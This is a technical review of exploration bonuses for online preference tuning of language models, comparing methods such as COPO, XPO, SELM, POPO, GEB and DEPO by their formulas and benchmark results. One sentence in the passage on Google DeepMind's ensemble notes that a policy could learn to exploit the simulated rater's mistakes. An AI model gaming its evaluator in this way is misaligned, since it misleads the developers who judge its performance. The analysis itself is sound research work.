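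The radius is largest on inputs unlike anything in the data, but Lobel and colleagues report that the network's output tends to be close to 0 there, which implies a very large count. They correct this by adding the output of a second, frozen network with random weights, scaled so that a new input starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on rare inputs. Without these two changes, the estimates in a simple maze were accurate for positions visited more than five times but inaccurate for very new ones.

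Bai and colleagues mention neither measure, although nearly every response from a language model is new. Without them, COPO may give its smallest bonus to the least familiar responses. This could help keep the policy away from nonsense, but an exploration bonus is meant to favor unfamiliar responses.

### How COPO uses the counts

COPO's network takes as input the last hidden state of a frozen language model, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Bai and colleagues describe two hidden layers with 32 and 20 units, but their list of settings gives the sizes as 4,096, 32 and 20, which suggests that the 20 units are the output, one for each coin. Such a network has about 132,000 weights.

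The comparisons come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Bai and colleagues split it into three parts and use one in each round:

1. The policy writes one response to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks this response against the two in the dataset. The best and the worst of the three form the new comparison.
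3. The coin-flipping network trains on the policy's responses for one pass.
4. The policy trains on the new comparisons with the bonus added to the DPO objective.

Each round has new prompts and one response per prompt, so almost every prompt-response pair in the counting data occurs once. Any differences between pseudo-counts must therefore come from how the network generalises between hidden states. With only one pass over about 20,000 responses, the network probably distinguishes broad types of response at best.

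The network also trains only on the latest round's responses, so earlier rounds can affect the counts only through the weights carried over from them. Lobel and colleagues found that when old data dropped out of the training set, states their agent had visited often eventually looked new again.

The policy maximises

J(π) = −L_DPO(π) + α · E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ]

where the expectation is over prompts in the data and responses from the current policy. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and α to 0.1 for Llama-3 and 0.01 for Zephyr. COPO is thus a hybrid. The pseudo-counts come from collected data, but the policy's own probabilities determine how much each response contributes to the bonus. A new response with a bonus of 1 and a probability of one in a million adds only 0.000001 to the average. The policy would also have to sample it before the bonus could directly raise its probability, so COPO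 keeps some of the weakness of passive exploration.

The gradient of the bonus raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to 1/√(N + λ), but only differences between responses to the same prompt have any effect. If every response to a prompt has a bonus of 0.8, the average bonus is 0.8 whatever the policy does.

Bai and colleagues write this gradient as an average over the reference model's responses, weighted by exp(r̂/β), and conclude that it favours responses that are both new and high in reward. But exp(r̂/β) is π/π_ref, the factor that converts an average over the reference model's responses into one over the policy's. The bonus therefore acts on whatever responses the policy already tends to produce, and doesn't in itself favour high rewards. The preference for better responses has to come from the DPO loss.

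The sampling settings further limit how the bonus can affect the data. Bai and colleagues collect responses at temperature 0, so the policy is deterministic and always chooses the most likely token, even though they warn that a deterministic policy can't extend coverage. Coverage can still grow because the policy and the prompts change between rounds. But for a given prompt, the bonus changes the collected data only if it changes the single response the policy produces.

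### COPO's results

Bai and colleagues ran three rounds on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared COPO with online DPO and with SELM, which derives its bonus from the policy's own probabilities. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
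| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 |
| Llama-3, online DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |
| Llama-3, COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 |

COPO has the highest length-corrected win rate in every round on both models. Its lead is smaller on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, where its final score on Llama-3 is 8.32 out of 10, against 8.25 for SELM and 8.18 for online DPO. Without the length correction, SELM has a higher final win rate than COPO on Llama-3, 34.78% against 32.94%.

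However, better exploration probably doesn't explain most of COPO's lead on Zephyr. COPO was already 5.9 points ahead of online DPO after the first round, when the starting model had written the new responses for every method, so the bonus couldn't yet have improved the data. The bonus could have changed the policy directly during training, but its weight on Zephyr was a tenth of its weight on Llama-3, where the first-round lead was only 2.8 points. After the first round, COPO improved less than online DPO on both models.

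The training methods also differed. Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, while the baseline results came from training all the weights. They present this as a handicap for COPO, but updating fewer weights can also prevent overfitting, so it is hard to tell how much of COPO's lead comes from the bonus.

A better test is to vary α within COPO, which they did on Llama-3:

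| Length-controlled win rate (%) | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 32.89 | 33.68 | 33.70 |
| Round 2 | 33.18 | 34.30 | 34.61 |
| Round 3 | 33.76 | 35.54 | 34.82 |

The advantage of α = 0.1 over α = 0.01 grows from 0.8 points to 1.8, as one would expect if exploration gradually improved the data. With α = 0.5, the average bonus was high in the first two rounds and then fell, and performance barely improved in the last round. The table has no run with α = 0, so we can't tell how much having a bonus at all helps or hurts. The differences are also small for a benchmark with 805 prompts.

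The most encouraging result comes from a test with only 20 per cent of the data. COPO's lead over online DPO grew from 1.7 points in the first round to 3.6 in the third, when COPO scored 31.80, SELM 29.25 and online DPO 28.16. COPO also improved the most after the first round, which fits the expectation that a bonus should matter more when the initial data cover less. But when Bai and colleagues added the same bonus to KTO, another preference-tuning method, the lead shrank from 2.1 points to 1.2.

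The choice of annotator affected scores more than the exploration method did. Replacing the annotator PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised COPO's score on Llama-3 from 35.54 to 41.78 and SELM's from 34.67 to 39.21.

On Zephyr, the average length of COPO's responses rose from 1,633 characters in the first round to 1,739 in the third. Between the last two rounds, the length-controlled win rate fell slightly while the uncorrected win rate rose. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer responses because they look new. This is plausible, but online DPO, which has no bonus, produced responses that grew by 119 characters over the same rounds, slightly more than COPO's 106. On Llama-3, COPO's responses became a little shorter.

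### Coin flips in reasoning tasks

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses coin-flipping networks for mathematics problems, where it is easier to see what the counts contribute. The paper applies them to tree search, in which a program explores several continuations of a partial solution and favours those it has visited less. Ordinary visit counts treat two wordings of the same approach as separate branches, so the search can repeat an approach it has already tried. The method replaces these counts with pseudo-counts from a linear coin-flipping network on the model's hidden states.

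Changing only the counts, with the trained model held fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. This is good evidence that hidden states can be used to tell when two differently worded solutions take the same approach. Because the network is linear, the result also gives some support to the radius.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, which uses pseudo-counts as an extra reward during training. Adding MERCI to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent. MERCI calculates a bonus for every token and needs several filters to avoid rewarding novelty for its own sake. The filters keep only the largest bonuses, discard isolated ones, and remove bonuses for pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters. COPO has no comparable filter,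 but it may be less sensitive to odd tokens because it uses one hidden state for the whole response.

### Disagreement between reward models

Unlike counts and radii, an ensemble takes into account how the labels turned out. It consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, the models should learn similar rewards. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on their initial weights, so they tend to disagree.

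Suppose 100 reward models predict how likely response A is to beat response B. If all of them predict 0.5, they rate the two as equally good, and another label would add little. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but a label would help show which half is right. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

This variance also handles lopsided comparisons well. If half the models predict a reward gap of 5 and half predict a gap of 8, the gaps differ a lot, but the predicted probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9997. The variance of these probabilities is about 0.00001, so a method that selects high-variance pairs would not request a label for this one.

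Training 100 full language models as reward models would take far too much compute. An *epistemic neural network* avoids this by giving the reward model an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions, which share most of their parameters. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used such a network to choose which responses to show to raters. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, draws plausible reward functions at random and picks two different responses that each score highest under one of them. This method reached high performance with far fewer labels, but the labels improved only the reward model, and the language model stayed fixed.

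Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind later trained both models together in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), starting with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The reward model uses the same underlying network, with a main reward head and 100 pairs of small networks on top. Each pair consists of a frozen network with random weights and a trainable one, and adding their outputs to the main reward gives one member of the ensemble. These additions increase the parameter count by less than 5 per cent.

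The frozen networks make the members' predictions differ at first. With enough comparisons, each trainable network learns to cancel its frozen network's output, and the predictions converge. Lobel and colleagues use a frozen random network for much the same reason, to keep unfamiliar inputs from being treated as familiar.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the 100 ensemble members. For one prompt, which asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

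After each batch of 64 labels, the algorithm updates the main reward model, then the trainable networks, and then the policy. The policy learns by reinforcement learning from the main reward model's preference probabilities. Its training objective has no exploration bonus, so it gets no reward for writing responses with high uncertainty. Uncertainty affects only which of its responses receive labels, and the ensemble can select an unusual response only after the policy produces it.

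Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 training prompts and replaced human raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched standard offline training with 200,000.

They also project a thousandfold reduction in labels, with 1 million giving the same result as 1 billion. They fitted curves to the win rates and extended them, in the case of offline training to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested. This projection is best treated as a rough guess, unlike the tenfold figure, which they measured.

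The tenfold reduction in labels can't be credited to the ensemble alone, because the full algorithm also differs from the offline baseline in other ways. The algorithm updates both models after every batch, whereas the baseline collects all its labels from the starting policy. It also adds a small positive constant, called an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal for each response. Without the nudge, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed.

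Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. One retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels. The other keeps the frequent updates and the nudge but picks two of the 16 responses at random to label. Comparing this second version with the full algorithm comes closest to isolating the ensemble's value. They plot the win rates of all four methods and conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring large gains, but they don't state how many labels each saves. The larger reward head is unlikely to explain the difference, since it didn't help the other versions.

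Another important limitation of the experiment is that the simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and also judges the final win rates. A policy that learned to exploit the rater's mistakes would therefore score higher. AlpacaEval at least uses a different judge from the model that labelled COPO's training data.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline training but wasn't competitive with the version that used a reward model. This result raises doubts about DEPO and COPO, which both build on DPO, though the experiment tested neither method.

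Unlike a coverage matrix, an ensemble can handle features that change during training, because the small networks on top of them keep training too. But all 100 members use the same features. If those features miss a difference that matters to raters, the members will agree and all be wrong.

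## Bonuses derived from the current policy

Coverage matrices, counting networks and ensembles all have to run alongside the language model. In May 2024, three groups published nearly the same bonus that needs none of these, using only probabilities that the policy and the reference model already provide. Xie and colleagues introduced XPO in the paper where they proved that passive exploration can fail. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, which later served as a baseline for COPO.

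### Rewarding a high achievable value

A limited set of comparisons usually fits many reward functions about equally well. All three methods favour the ones under which a policy could do best. For a reward function r, the best achievable value is

J*(r) = max over π of { E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) }

The optimistic reward estimate is the r that minimises L(r) − α · J*(r), where L(r) is the ordinary loss on the labels. If the estimate is too high, new labels correct it, as with the optimistic bandit rule.

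Searching over all policies for every candidate reward would be hopeless, but the exact solution behind DPO makes it unnecessary. If π_r is the best policy for r, rearranging that solution gives

r(x, y) − β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = β log Z(x)

The average of the left side over π_r's own responses is J*(r). Since the right side doesn't depend on y, an average over any other responses to the same prompts gives the same number. Cen and colleagues average over a fixed *calibration distribution* π_cal:

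J*(r) = E_cal[ r(x, y) ] − β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The first term is arbitrary, because the Bradley–Terry model allows adding any constant to the rewards for a prompt. Cen and colleagues therefore require the average reward under π_cal to be zero, which leaves the bonus

G(π) = −β · E_cal[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

This bonus grows as the policy makes the calibration responses less likely. It contains no reward model, no features and no estimate of uncertainty.

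For the earlier prompt with responses A, B and C, two policies with probabilities (0.74, 0.25, 0.01) and (0.074, 0.025, 0.901) had the same DPO loss because the data compared only A and B. Suppose the reference model, which also serves as π_cal, gives the three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The bonus is then 0.14β for the first policy and 2.37β for the second, so it breaks the tie in favour of the policy that usually answers with C. The next round of labels would show whether C is a good response.

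Gradient training may not reach the best solution, however. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The bonus then changes the score of response y in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y), which is zero for every response at the start of training. Once the DPO loss has made A three times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.744, 0.248 and 0.009, so the bonus raises A's score, lowers B's and slightly lowers C's. This amplifies what the policy has already learned and moves it away from C, the untested response. Xie and colleagues warn that their bonus makes the training objective non-convex, so gradient steps can settle on a solution other than the best one. Their guarantee assumes that training finds the best one.

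Sampling changes the bonus's effect, because a program has to estimate the average from a finite number of responses. If C is missing from the sample, the bonus directly lowers only the probabilities of A and B, and C gains some of what they lose. In a sample of 50 responses from this reference model, C is missing about 60 per cent of the time. For a language model, any sample misses nearly every possible response, so in practice the bonus lowers the probabilities of the sampled responses and of any others the network treats as similar.

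### XPO, VPO and SELM in practice

The three methods differ mainly in which responses they push down.

| | Bonus for one response | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | −log π(y\|x) | Reference model's responses in theory, collected pairs in the experiments |
| VPO | −β log[ π(y\|x) / π_ref(y\|x) ] | A fixed calibration distribution |
| SELM | −β log π(y\|x) | Responses from the reference model, which changes every round |

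Leaving π_ref out of the logarithm makes no difference to training, since its probabilities are fixed during an update.

In XPO's theoretical version, the current policy writes one response of each pair and the reference model writes the other. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, but they drew both from it in their experiments. They ran three rounds, with the bonus weight α set to 0.00001, then 0.000005, then zero. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss initially raises the log-probability of a preferred response with a weight of 0.05, which is 5,000 times the bonus weight in the first round.

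XPO scored below iterative DPO after the first round and above it after the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO's length-controlled win rate was 22.1 per cent after the first round, compared with 23.3 for iterative DPO, and 29.4 after the third, compared with 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it finished at 27.2, compared with 24.9. This pattern would be expected if exploration lowers performance early and raises it later, but Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so these results don't establish that the bonus helped.

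Cen and colleagues tested VPO's online form on small bandit problems, where they could average over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than a method without a bonus during the first 100 iterations, but lower regret in the long run. These results are cleaner evidence for the principle, although the problems had only 10 or 50 possible responses and were far simpler than writing text. On a fixed dataset, VPO uses the same term with the opposite sign.

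SELM replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round, so its bonus pushes each new policy away from the previous one. In the SELM paper, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the gradient as an average over the current policy's responses. Each response's probability is pushed down with weight exp(−r̂/β), so the push is strongest for responses with a low implicit reward. They argue that this makes SELM more selective than DPO, which tends to shift probability indiscriminately from the reference model's responses to unseen ones. However, this selection relies on the policy's current reward estimates, which are least reliable for unseen responses.

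SELM used the same settings that had been tuned for iterative DPO, which makes the comparison fairer than most. With Zephyr, an α of 0.0001 gave nearly the same results as DPO, and a large α worked poorly. At intermediate values, SELM won direct comparisons even against DPO trained on twice as much data. But its final leads on AlpacaEval 2.0, about 2 points with Zephyr and 1.5 with Llama-3, are smaller than the variation that Xie and colleagues report between runs.

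### POPO's bonus on the win rate

Chen and colleagues argue that an optimistic method should raise estimated win rates and leave rewards alone. Raising an estimated reward gap from 5 to 8 adds 3 to the reward but only 0.006 to the probability of winning. A reward-based bonus therefore encourages exaggerations that the labels can hardly correct. Their method, POPO, uses the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler:

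G(π) = E[ σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) ) ]

Here the policy writes y, the sampler writes y′, and r̂ is the implicit reward. This bonus always lies between 0 and 1.

A high win rate against a weak sampler doesn't guarantee a high reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy's response is at most 1 unit of reward better than the sampler's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times the shortfall in win probability, where R_max is the range of possible rewards.

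SE-POPO keeps the sampler strong enough by replacing it at intervals:

1. The reference model serves as the first sampler.
2. POPO trains a policy from the reference model for a fixed number of rounds, with the sampler unchanged.
3. The resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next interval, and POPO starts again from the reference model.

Training can make progress even with a poor sampler. If the best response would beat the sampler's almost every time, a policy that wins nearly as often must be clearly better than the sampler. Each interval therefore raises the sampler's reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max intervals are enough. The resulting bound on the number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of R_max, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially.

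The formula for G(π) needs new responses from the policy throughout training. Chen and colleagues found this too slow and dropped the part that depends on y, which leaves

σ( −β log[ π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] )

This bonus requires only the sampler's responses, which the training data already contain. Like the 2024 bonuses, it lowers the probability of those responses, but the strength of its effect depends on the implicit reward. The effect is strongest when the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability, and it falls to under 3 per cent of that strength when the implicit reward reaches −5. The effect of XPO's term stays equally strong however unlikely the response has become.

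Chen and colleagues prove that dropping the first part changes the bonus by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between the best policy for the estimated reward and the reference model. This bound is useful when β is tiny, as their theorem requires, but at β = 0.1 it can be vacuous. For example, if the best response has 200 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.7, the divergence is about 71 and the bound is 3.6, but the change can never exceed 1 because both values lie between 0 and 1.

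### SE-POPO's results

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. They tested the final models with the same annotator and with outside judges.

| After the third round | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same annotator (%) | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same annotator (%) | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
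| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads in every comparison, but usually by a small margin. Chen and colleagues consider the tests judged by the training annotator most relevant, because in real use the same people would supply the training labels and judge the result. On those tests, SE-POPO is 0.3 and 0.6 points ahead of XPO. Its largest lead is on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they say offers little insight into practical performance. On nine academic tests, however, SE-POPO scored highest on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

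The two methods with bonuses also write slightly longer responses. Chen and colleagues say this is because both bonuses reward lowering the log-probability of sampled responses, which inherently encourages longer text. They suspect that the full POPO bonus would counteract this, because the part they dropped favours shorter responses, but they couldn't run that version. The bonus can explain only a small part of the growth in length. DPO's responses grew from 1,182 to 2,257 characters without any bonus, and SE-POPO's were only about a hundred characters longer.

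A separate test gives more direct support for refreshing the sampler. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the latest policy and once with one of them from the original model. After the third round, the first version beat the original model 91.2 per cent of the time, and the second did so 89.4 per cent of the time. They also report a substantial difference in average reward. Their table lists the higher third-round reward under the second version, evidently by mistake, since this contradicts their description and their main results. Replacing an outdated sampler helps even without an exploration bonus, so some of SE-POPO's advantage over a fixed-sampler method could come from the sampler alone.

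### The case that these bonuses are not optimistic

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind VPO and SELM doesn't produce exploration at all. They start from J*(r) as the bonus. Inserting the best policy for r turns it into

J*(r) = β log E_ref[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

for each prompt. They then replace r with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), as DPO does. The exponential becomes π/π_ref, and its average over the reference model's responses is

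Σ π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy. Training with it gives the same policies as training without it.

The result is worse under some other penalties on distance from the reference model. With the Hellinger distance, for example, the same steps give a bonus proportional to E_ref[√(π/π_ref)], apart from a constant. This is largest when the policy equals the reference model, so the supposed exploration bonus rewards the policy for staying close to that model. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expectation is 1 for a policy that does the same, 0.89 for one that splits evenly, and 0.6 for one that reverses the probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the same happens for a broad family of penalties, including the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two distributions.

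The algebra is correct, but it doesn't refute the guarantees for VPO and SELM, because their bonuses differ from the one Li and colleagues analyse. Adding 10 to all rewards raises J*(r) by 10 without changing the fit to the labels, so the objective has no optimum until the reward's arbitrary constant is fixed. Replacing r with the implicit reward fixes the constant at the one value that makes J*(r) zero. VPO instead sets the average reward under π_cal to zero, which leaves a bonus that varies with the policy. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses, which has the same effect.

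Fixing the constant in SELM's way also reverses the result for the other penalties. SELM's bonus is the largest value, over all policies, of

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − E_ref[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( π, π_ref )

where D is the penalty. The reference model itself scores exactly 0, so the bonus is never negative, and it is positive whenever the best policy for r differs from the reference model. This argument works for any of these penalties. The formula for the DPO loss becomes less convenient without the KL divergence, however, and Li and colleagues are right that the simple terms of the three methods don't carry over.

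Li and colleagues are also right that VPO's implementation departs from its theory. They report that it uses rejected responses in place of samples from π_cal. The theory requires a distribution that doesn't depend on the algorithm, but rejected responses depend on both the changing policy and the labels. XPO's guarantee has a separate proof, which Li and colleagues don't dispute, but it covers the version in which the reference model writes the second response. Both guarantees are thus sound, but they cover algorithms that differ from the ones that were run.

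A regret guarantee also does not always imply an improvement over passive exploration. VPO's regret bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. This factor is about 160,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1, and it grows exponentially in 1/β, as the delay under passive exploration can. XPO's bound has no such dependence on β.

A bonus computed from past comparisons avoids the problem with the constant because it differs between responses to the same prompt. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add such a bonus to the fitted reward and prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for the KL divergence and many other penalties. With a linear reward, the radius bounds the uncertainty used in their bonus. With other reward models, computing the bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every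 round.

### The corrected bonus

Li and colleagues call their method the general exploratory bonus (GEB). They define optimism by how the bonus changes as the policy's probability for a response changes. The more often past policies have produced a response, the less the bonus should encourage it. Because the combined probability under all past policies is hard to compute, they use the reference model's probability instead.

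GEB, the bonus proposed by Li and colleagues, contains a function u that falls as the policy's probability π rises. With the KL penalty, the bonus equals E_ref[u], apart from constants, and they test three choices of u that give −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). All three lower the probability of the reference model's responses, with more weight on the common ones. The terms that XPO and SELM use in practice have the same form, with u = 1 − log π, so GEB both corrects these methods and explains why they can work. In training, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

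Two models were trained for three rounds with a reward model as the annotator, and the evaluation measured how often each trained model beat its starting model. The baselines included a version with the faulty theoretical bonus.

| Win rate (%) | KL, Mistral | KL, Llama-3 | Hellinger, Mistral | Hellinger, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 | 72.69 | 71.11 |
| Faulty bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 | 71.54 | 68.17 |
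| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 | – | – |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 | – | – |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 | – | – |
| GEB, three variants | 79.71–81.00 | 74.34–74.98 | 73.97–75.69 | 71.68–73.26 |

Consistent with the theory, the faulty bonus makes no difference under the KL penalty and lowers the win rate under the Hellinger distance. The case for GEB over the earlier methods is weaker. The best of its three variants leads the best earlier method by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama-3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the variants scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 per cent under the KL penalty, against 25.7 for DPO.

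As intended, GEB led the policy to write more responses that had a low probability under the reference model. But the variety of the text barely changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB.

An experiment on mathematics gives stronger support. Li and colleagues started from about 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve in two attempts, which left 12,000 whose correct answers the model rarely found. Exploration should matter most on such problems. They paired correct with incorrect solutions and trained with DPO or GEB. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts averaged 56.9 per cent for DPO and between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent for the GEB variants. On OlympiadBench, the gain was 7 to 8 points. The experiment did not include XPO, VPO or SELM, so it provides little evidence on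 whether GEB's form of the bonus is better than theirs.

### Low reference probability as a sign of uncertainty

In the first round, the reference model has generated all the collected responses, so it is reasonable to treat responses that are rare under it as uncertain. This becomes less accurate as training continues. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, but the policy learns to produce it often and annotators judge it 500 times. Its reference probability is still one in a million, but if it differs from its rivals along one feature axis, with λ = 1, the radius along that axis has fallen from 1 to about 0.045. Li and colleagues suggest that later checkpoints could replace the reference model, as in SELM, and this would help.

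Length causes a second problem, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. At an average probability of 0.7 per token, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ and a 400-token response about 10⁻⁶², but the longer response isn't 10³¹ times more uncertain. Such small probabilities also make −π negligible and 1/π extremely large, so GEB's practical version presumably rescales the probabilities.

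Rare responses also include incoherent ones, and a rare wording may express a point that annotators have judged many times. The radius also handles incoherent responses poorly, but it can stay small for a familiar point in new words if the hidden states are similar. A response that is common under the reference model can still be uncertain. In the earlier example with two separately compared pairs, all four responses were familiar, but the comparisons did not show whether A was better than C. Detecting that gap requires a record of which responses annotators compared.

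### How the two kinds of bonus differ

DEPO's bonus builds directly on POPO's. Writing Δ for the difference in implicit reward between the policy's response and the sampler's, the full versions are

POPO: E[ σ( Δ ) ]

DEPO: E[ σ( Δ + b ) ]

where b is the radius times the confidence width. If Δ is 0, the POPO value is 0.5 for every pair. DEPO's is 0.52 for a well-covered pair with b = 0.1 and 0.73 for an unfamiliar one with b = 1. As comparisons accumulate in every direction, b approaches zero and the two bonuses become the same.

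| | Policy-based: XPO, VPO, SELM, POPO, GEB | Data-based: DEPO, COPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of uncertainty | Distance from the reference model or sampler, as a substitute | Past comparisons in DEPO, past responses in COPO |
| Fresh samples from the policy | Only for POPO's full version | For COPO and DEPO's full version |
| Features | None | Hidden states of a frozen model |
| Effect of a new comparison | Changes the policy, and in some methods adds a response to push down | Lowers the uncertainty of similar pairs or responses |

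Sampling therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of bonus. Zhang and colleagues motivate DEPO by arguing that bonuses averaged over the current policy's responses are hard to estimate when data are sparse. This applies to POPO's full version, but not to its practical version or the 2024 methods, which average over other responses. The DEPO paper's other argument, which applies to more of these methods, is that a few unlucky labels can make a good kind of response look bad. The policy then soon stops producing it, and a bonus with no record of coverage can't account for how few labels led to this.

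Policy-based methods have the advantage of not needing features, so they can't be harmed by a poor choice of hidden layer or a projection that fails to separate two directions. They still generalise between responses, but through the network's weights, where lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of similar ones. Nobody can inspect this generalisation directly, whereas with a feature-based method a program can print the radius of any pair before asking for a label.

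The two kinds of bonus also behave differently when a comparison is repeated. In XPO's formula, each copy adds another term of the same size, so a response that appears 100 times contributes 100 times as much as one that appears once. The DPO loss grows too, so the balance between the bonus and the loss stays much the same until someone changes α. Xie and colleagues do this by hand, setting α to zero in the last round. The radius shrinks as comparisons repeat, without any such schedule. With λ = 1 and a unit difference along one axis, it falls from 1 to 0.71 after the first comparison, while the hundredth lowers it only from 0.1000 to 0.0995.

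## Adding the data-based bonus to the DPO loss

In its ideal form, DEPO's bonus rewards the policy for writing responses unlike those in past comparisons. The version that Zhang and colleagues use for training replaces the policy's new responses with stored ones. Under their formula, the radius then has very little influence on the policy.

### One round of DEPO

The algorithm starts with no comparisons and a coverage matrix V equal to λI. Each round has six steps:

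1. A program draws a prompt x. The policy writes a response y, and the sampler writes a response y′.
2. An annotator marks one of the two as preferred, and the comparison joins the historical data.
3. The program computes the pair's feature difference ψ and adds its outer product to V.
4. It uses the new V to recalculate the uncertainty b of every past pair. This is the pair's radius times a scaling factor.
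5. The policy trains on all comparisons so far, with the bonus added to the DPO objective.
6. After every H rounds, the latest policy becomes the sampler.

The first two steps don't use the radius. The policy samples its response in the ordinary way, and the annotator labels the resulting pair. Uncertainty can therefore affect future comparisons only through step 5, by changing the policy that samples later responses.

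The historical data consist only of comparisons that DEPO has collected. A developer could fill V from an existing dataset before the first round, but the published algorithm starts with all directions equally untested.

When the program calculates a pair's b, V already includes that pair's own comparison. Adding the comparison changes the pair's radius from r to r/√(1 + r²), so a radius of 1 becomes 0.71 and a radius of 10 becomes 0.995. A stored pair's radius is therefore always below 1, however unusual the pair is.

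The algorithm collects one comparison per round, while the experiments used three rounds with a large batch of prompts in each. The default, drawing both responses from the current policy, corresponds to H = 1.

### The ideal objective

With Δ again standing for the difference in implicit reward between the policy's response and the sampler's, the ideal form of DEPO maximises

−L_DPO(π) + α · E[ σ( Δ + b ) ]

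where the average is over prompts, responses y from the policy in training and responses y′ from the sampler. If b is a valid bound on the error of the estimated reward gap, the true gap is at most Δ + b. The bonus is then the highest win rate that past comparisons still allow.

The radius is the same in both directions, but the objective counts the uncertainty only in favor of the policy's response, which makes it optimistic about the policy.

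A change in the policy affects this average in two ways. It changes how often the policy writes each response, and it changes the implicit rewards inside Δ. The gradient has a term for each:

E[ σ(Δ + b) · ∇log π(y|x) ] + β · E[ σ′(Δ + b) · ( ∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x) ) ]

Here σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than 0.25.

The term on the left uses σ(Δ + b) as a reward and makes responses with above-average values more likely. For example, if Δ = 0, a familiar response with b = 0.1 has a value of 0.52 and an unfamiliar one with b = 1 has a value of 0.73, so this term moves probability towards the unfamiliar response.

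The term on the right instead gives the unfamiliar response less weight, with a slope of 0.197 compared with 0.249 for the familiar one. The term is also small because it is multiplied by β, which is usually 0.1 or less. Almost all of the incentive to explore therefore comes from the term on the left.

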